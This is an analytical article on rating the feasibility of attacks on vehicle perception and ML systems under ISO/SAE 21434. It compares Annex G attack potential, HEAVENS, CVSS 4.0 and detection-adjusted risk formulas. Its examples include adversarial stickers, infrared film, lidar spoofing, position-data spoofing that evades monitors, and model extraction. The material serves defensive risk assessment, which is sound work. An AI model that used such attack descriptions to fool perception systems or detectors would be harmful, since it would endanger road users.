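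Stickers are a harder test, which Breier and Hou did not intend because they exclude sensor spoofing. Attacks that use stickers to hide signs have been published, so the follower rule gives them 1–5 points and a risk of 5 for severe harm. But 28 of 30 attempts on production cars failed, so the rule overrates the attack for most cars.

The carmaker can correct this by driving its own car past the published stickers. If they all fail, the evidence supports rating an attacker who has to develop a new one, with a sum of 31 or 18 and a risk of 2 or 4. But the test needs many runs, because a sticker that works on one drive in ten would still fail three times in a row 73% of the time. The chance of seeing only failures from such a sticker doesn't fall below 5% until the 29th drive. The carmaker would also have to repeat the test whenever an update changed the model, and the results would be weak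 evidence about stickers nobody has designed yet.

Breier and Hou also compare attacks without adding points. One attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same harm and needs no higher level of any factor. Making false position data from recordings dominates the version that requires the car's design data, because the attacker needs less time, skill and knowledge for the same effect. Using a mirror dominates using a laser against the lidar if the mirror can hide the same obstacle.

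This comparison uses only the order of the levels, so the 13-point jump in elapsed time cannot distort it. But it often cannot rank two attacks. Repeating a known glitch takes specialised equipment but no roadside access, while putting up a poster takes roadside access but no specialised equipment, so neither attack dominates the other.

### Dropping elapsed time or softening the jump

The vehicle security method HEAVENS leaves out elapsed time, which its developers consider a secondary factor. Expertise, knowledge, window of opportunity and equipment each score 0 to 3. Röttgermann and colleagues translate the sums into Annex G's levels: 0–3 is high, 4–6 medium, 7–9 low and higher sums very low. Their table also lists 9 as very low, so that sum is ambiguous.

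Röttgermann and colleagues compared HEAVENS with the attack-potential method over all 256 combinations of the four factors. They report equal ratings in 189 cases, a higher rating from HEAVENS in 55 and a lower one in 12, with no difference greater than one level. They set elapsed time to half the sum of the other four factors, so an attack that was easy in other respects always got a short time. Because elapsed time never varied independently, the comparison does not show that analysts can do without it.

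The printed tables do not reproduce those counts either. Recalculating all 256 combinations from the tables gives at most 94 equal ratings, and 44 combinations differ by two levels. For example, an attack that needs multiple experts and strictly confidential knowledge scores 28.5 with the derived time, a rating of very low, but 6 under HEAVENS, a rating of medium.

An alternative is to keep elapsed time but return to the scale that *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* describes for EVITA and ISO/IEC 18045. It gives 10 points, not 17, for up to six months. It also splits Annex G's wide high band into 0–9 and 10–13, called "basic" and "enhanced-basic" attack potential. The next table compares the three scales:

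| Attack | Measured difficulty | Annex G | HEAVENS | Older scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sign, working poster | Easy | 1–5, high | 1–2, high | 1–5, basic |
| False position data, wiring tap | Intermediate | 12, high | 4, medium | 12, enhanced-basic |
| Fake sign, new poster | Intermediate | 24, low | 3, high | 17, medium |
| False position data, new Bluetooth attack | Intermediate | 31, very low | 5, medium | 24, low |
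| Lidar laser, follower | Hard | 21, low | 6, medium | 21, low |
| New glitch on Tesla's computer | Hard | 27, very low | 3, high | 20, low |

HEAVENS does not rate the time an attack takes, so nobody has to argue about whether development took four weeks or ten. But time was the main difficulty in the Tesla glitch, so HEAVENS rates its feasibility as high even though it took the students months. Over the 15 attacks with a measured difficulty, HEAVENS puts 36 of the 72 pairs in the right order, compared with 55 for Annex G.

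The older scale puts 65 pairs in the right order and ties the other seven. Most of the gain comes from splitting the high band, which separates the poster from the wiring tap. This result is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test because the same cases exposed the problem. The scale still jumps at one month, though by 6 points instead of 13. A company would also have to add a column to its risk matrix and decide whether an enhanced-basic attack with severe impact has a risk value of 5 or 4.

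### Measuring the window of opportunity

Either a clearer definition or a measurement could resolve disagreement about the window of opportunity. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* takes the first approach, offering specific interpretations of the standard and adding to the examples in the standard's annex. Breier and Hou report that the paper proposes modified scales.

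The wiring tap scores 12 (high) if the window of opportunity describes the access the attack needs, and 18 (medium) if it describes the access a stranger has. If a company settled on one meaning, its teams would at least agree with each other, but they still wouldn't know which rating is better.

The motorway simulation by Kamtam and colleagues combines prior information with simulated traffic to estimate the probability of a successful attack. Movement matters for the packaged Bluetooth attack because a car at 70 mph passes through a 100 m stretch of radio coverage in about three seconds, while an attacker driving behind it could stay in range for much of the journey. The attack scores 18 (medium feasibility) if the window of opportunity is rated difficult, and 9 (high feasibility) if it is rated easy.

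A simulation could therefore give the analyst a reason for choosing one of these levels. But someone still has to decide which probability counts as easy, and every road and radio needs its own model. The approach also helps little with a poster that stays up for weeks or a computer on the attacker's own workbench.

### Recording effort, cost and success separately

Schröder and Breier keep attack time, computing resources and the number of steps separate because the three have no common unit. The same idea can cover the money and success rates that Annex G's methods ignore. For followers of the two light attacks, a record might look like this:

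| | Infrared film | Lidar laser |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Under $50 | About $13,700 |
| Remaining work | Minutes per pattern | Up to a month, assumed |
| Success from a moving car | 98% of images at 30 km/h, for a lower speed limit | 96–100% of measurements from 70 to 20 m, at 60 km/h |
| What the researchers attacked | Open models | A commercial lidar and its manufacturer's detector |

Another team can check these entries against the experiments more easily than it can check a sum of 4 or 21. The table does not rank the attacks by itself, because the film is far cheaper but the evidence that the laser works on a commercial product is stronger. ISO/SAE 21434 requires one rating for each path, so the separate values can support that rating but not replace it.

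Separate values can also contain mistakes. Schröder and Breier report a damage value of 4.62, which they calculate by subtracting each of four performance measures from 1 and adding the results. That total cannot exceed 4, and the published measures give 3.89.

Hamon and Junklewitz suggest two further entries. Reproducibility is whether someone else can rebuild the attack from the paper and code, and applicability is whether it works outside controlled conditions and against similar targets. They don't assign points to either. For example, an analyst could lower a follower's rating by one level if the evidence suggests the attack is not reproducible, and by another if it suggests the attack is not applicable.

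The hiding sticker would lose both levels because the Joint Research Centre could not establish a stable process for making one and most production cars were unaffected. Its rating would fall from high to low, and the risk for severe harm from 5 to 3. A working fake-sign poster would keep its high rating. The deduction matches the results on real cars better than the follower's score alone, but its size is arbitrary. It can also count the same difficulty twice if the analyst has already added time and expertise for rebuilding the attack.

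### Discounting attacks that a detector notices

ud din and Ahmed add detection to the risk formula:

R = 1 + I × F × E

I is 2 for severe impact, F is 2 for high feasibility and 1 for low, and E is the share of attacked samples on which the most sensitive monitor raises no alarm. They published these values for the attacks on the position signal:

| Attack | Original risk | E | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
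| Made from recordings only | 5 | 0.98 | 4.91 |
| Made with the car's design data | 3 | 0.98 | 2.96 |
| Frozen at one value | 5 | 0.34 | 2.35 |
| Replayed recording | 5 | 0.21 | 1.83 |
| Random values | 5 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Withheld | 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The hidden attacks now rank first, which they did not under the original risk values. The main weakness is that E is based on samples rather than whole attacks. A detector that raises an alarm on two thirds of samples will almost certainly notice the frozen signal within a fraction of a second, yet the formula still treats a third of the attack as undetected.

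For signs, the error can go the other way. From a moving car, the published defence against infrared patterns missed a quarter of the manipulated images, so E is 0.25 and the adjusted risk is 2. But if a single missed image is enough for the car to store a false speed limit, E should be the chance of missing at least one. Over ten independent images, that chance is 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰), which raises the adjusted risk to 4.8.

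A better E would be the share of complete attacks to which the car fails to respond in time. Withholding the signal pushed the simulated car out of its lane despite constant alarms, so the attack's adjusted risk of 1 is justified only if the car responds usefully to an alarm. A car that acted on every monitor would also have more false alarms. Seven monitors that each give false alarms on 1% of normal samples could together give them on up to 7%.

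### Adjusting the vector ratings to observed attacks

The attack-vector method would be wrong less often if its ratings reflected how attackers actually get in. In *PSP Framework*, Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) try to learn this from social media. Their software searches Twitter for posts about a type of attack, scores its popularity by views and interactions, and adjusts the ratings of the four vectors to match. It does this only for attacks that the vehicle's owner approves, such as engine tuning. For all other attacks, it keeps Annex G's ratings.

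Oberti and colleagues use the example of reprogramming an engine control unit. Attackers often do this through physical access, which Annex G gives a very low feasibility rating. When Oberti and colleagues used only recent posts, local access through the diagnostic socket ranked above physical access. The rating can therefore reflect changes in the market, but it also depends on the period the analyst chooses.

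Of the attacks rated here, this change best suits the one in which owners read a model through an open debug port in their own car. If posts showed that owners commonly did this, the vector rating could rise from very low to high, and the risk for severe harm from 2 to 5. The wiring tap would stay at very low, even though thieves have used that route, because the owner does not approve of a theft. The approach would also miss any attack that nobody has yet sold or discussed. Attackers could flood the site with false posts, and Oberti and colleagues plan a filter against this.

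They propose a second measure based on money. For devices that disable an excavator's particle filter, they estimate 1,406 buyers a year, a margin of €310 per device and three competing sellers. Each seller could recover a development cost of 1,406 × 310 / 3, or about €145,000, so they recommend a design that withstands an investment of that size. This measure would be a useful addition for extraction, where the attacker pays once and can sell the result many times, but it has no obvious use for rating attacks meant to cause a crash, from which the attacker expects no income.

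### CVSS version 4.0

CVSS 4.0, which FIRST published in 2023, splits the old complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers defences an attacker has to get around, and a new metric, attack requirements, covers conditions that must be present in the target's set-up or surroundings. User interaction has gained a middle option, passive, for attacks that people trigger through ordinary use.

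These metrics describe attacks on perception more clearly. The infrared film needs dim light and a camera without a filter, so its attack requirements are rated present. The false position data must get past detectors, so the complexity is high. Driving past a manipulated sign fits passive interaction reasonably well, so analysts would no longer have to choose between required and none.

Version 4.0 scores cannot be placed in Annex G's bands, because version 4.0 has no exploitability formula and so gives no E. It sorts combinations of metrics into groups and takes the score from a table that also includes the damage. An analyst could translate the version 4.0 answers back into version 3.1, but that discards the added detail. For the infrared film, an attack that costs less than $50, using a local vector and counting the attack requirements as high complexity and the passing driver as required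 interaction gives an E of 1.05. The rating would fall from medium to very low.

The new version also does not solve the problem with physical access. Its grouping puts every physical attack in the least exploitable class for access, whatever the other metrics are. It also puts attacks with high complexity, special requirements or both in the same class.

### Assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility

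The joint working group behind ISO/SAE 21434 has been developing a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, since November 2022. Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, expected publication in the first quarter of 2026. Breier and Hou still list it as "under publication" in a paper that cites a document from June 2026. An ISO/SAE Publicly Available Specification (PAS) is valid for three years, and the organisations can extend it once for another three.

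The supplement covers cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL) and targeted attack feasibility (TAF). A CAL sets how thoroughly engineers have to work on a security goal, for example how deeply they test. TAF is how feasible an attack should still be after the company has added its security controls. A carmaker can use TAF to tell a supplier how strong a control has to be.

CALs have the same weakness as the attack-vector method, because the example in Annex E derives them from impact and attack vector. According to Breier and Hou, a physical attack gets CAL1 for moderate or major impact and CAL2 for severe impact, the lowest level for each impact rating. Under an approach Wooderson presents, CAL1 would require no cybersecurity assessment. The open debug port could therefore get the least scrutiny even though it particularly needs it.

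TAF is more promising if the company measures it by attack potential. Suppose the target feasibility for copying a perception model is low or below. With the debug port open, the attack potential sum is 3. Closing the port leaves the known glitch at 8, which still means high feasibility, so the supplier also has to protect the boot process or show that the encryption holds. The supplier can stop adding protections once the rating meets the target.

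The same target is useless with the attack-vector method. The open port already has a very low rating, so the supplier meets the target by doing nothing. The rating for poisoned recordings that arrive over the network stays high however carefully the company checks them, and only cutting the connection would change it.

### What analysts can do under the present standard

Annex G is informative, so companies can adopt many of these changes now. The attack-vector method remains useful for early screening, when engineers know the interfaces but little else. They can use it to decide which interfaces to examine first, but should not close a path because of a very low rating. Closing paths on that basis would drop nine of the 26 cases rated here, including the open debug port and the wiring tap. Screening that excludes nothing saves little work, but a short list of interfaces takes little effort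 to make, and a wrongly excluded path may not come up again until somebody exploits it.

Once the design is known well enough, analysts can rate complete paths by attack potential, for both a first attacker and a follower. If development could take either more or less than a month, they should show both results. Producing two ratings doubles some of the work and lets a team choose the more convenient one. A company can limit this choice by deciding beforehand which attacker applies to which decision, and by revisiting the rating when somebody publishes the attack or a tool for it.

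CVSS is still practical for newly reported software flaws because its metrics are often already available. Breier and Hou recommend attack potential for hardware attacks that need evidence, even in companies that otherwise use another method, and attack potential also makes sense for roadside attacks and attacks on training data. However, mixing methods puts ratings with different meanings in one risk table. A software flaw that requires an ordinary online account gets at most a medium rating from CVSS, while copying a model through such an account can get a high rating from attack potential. The table should therefore name the method beside each rating.

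A company can also adopt the older time scale or its own definition of the window of opportunity, but it should expect questions. Röttgermann and colleagues, who carry out assessments themselves, consider it weak to argue that Annex G's methods are only recommendations, because those methods represent the state of the technology. A supplier's medium rating could also be low on its customer's scale. If the supplier records the level of each factor as well as the final rating, the customer can recalculate the sum on the Annex G scale.
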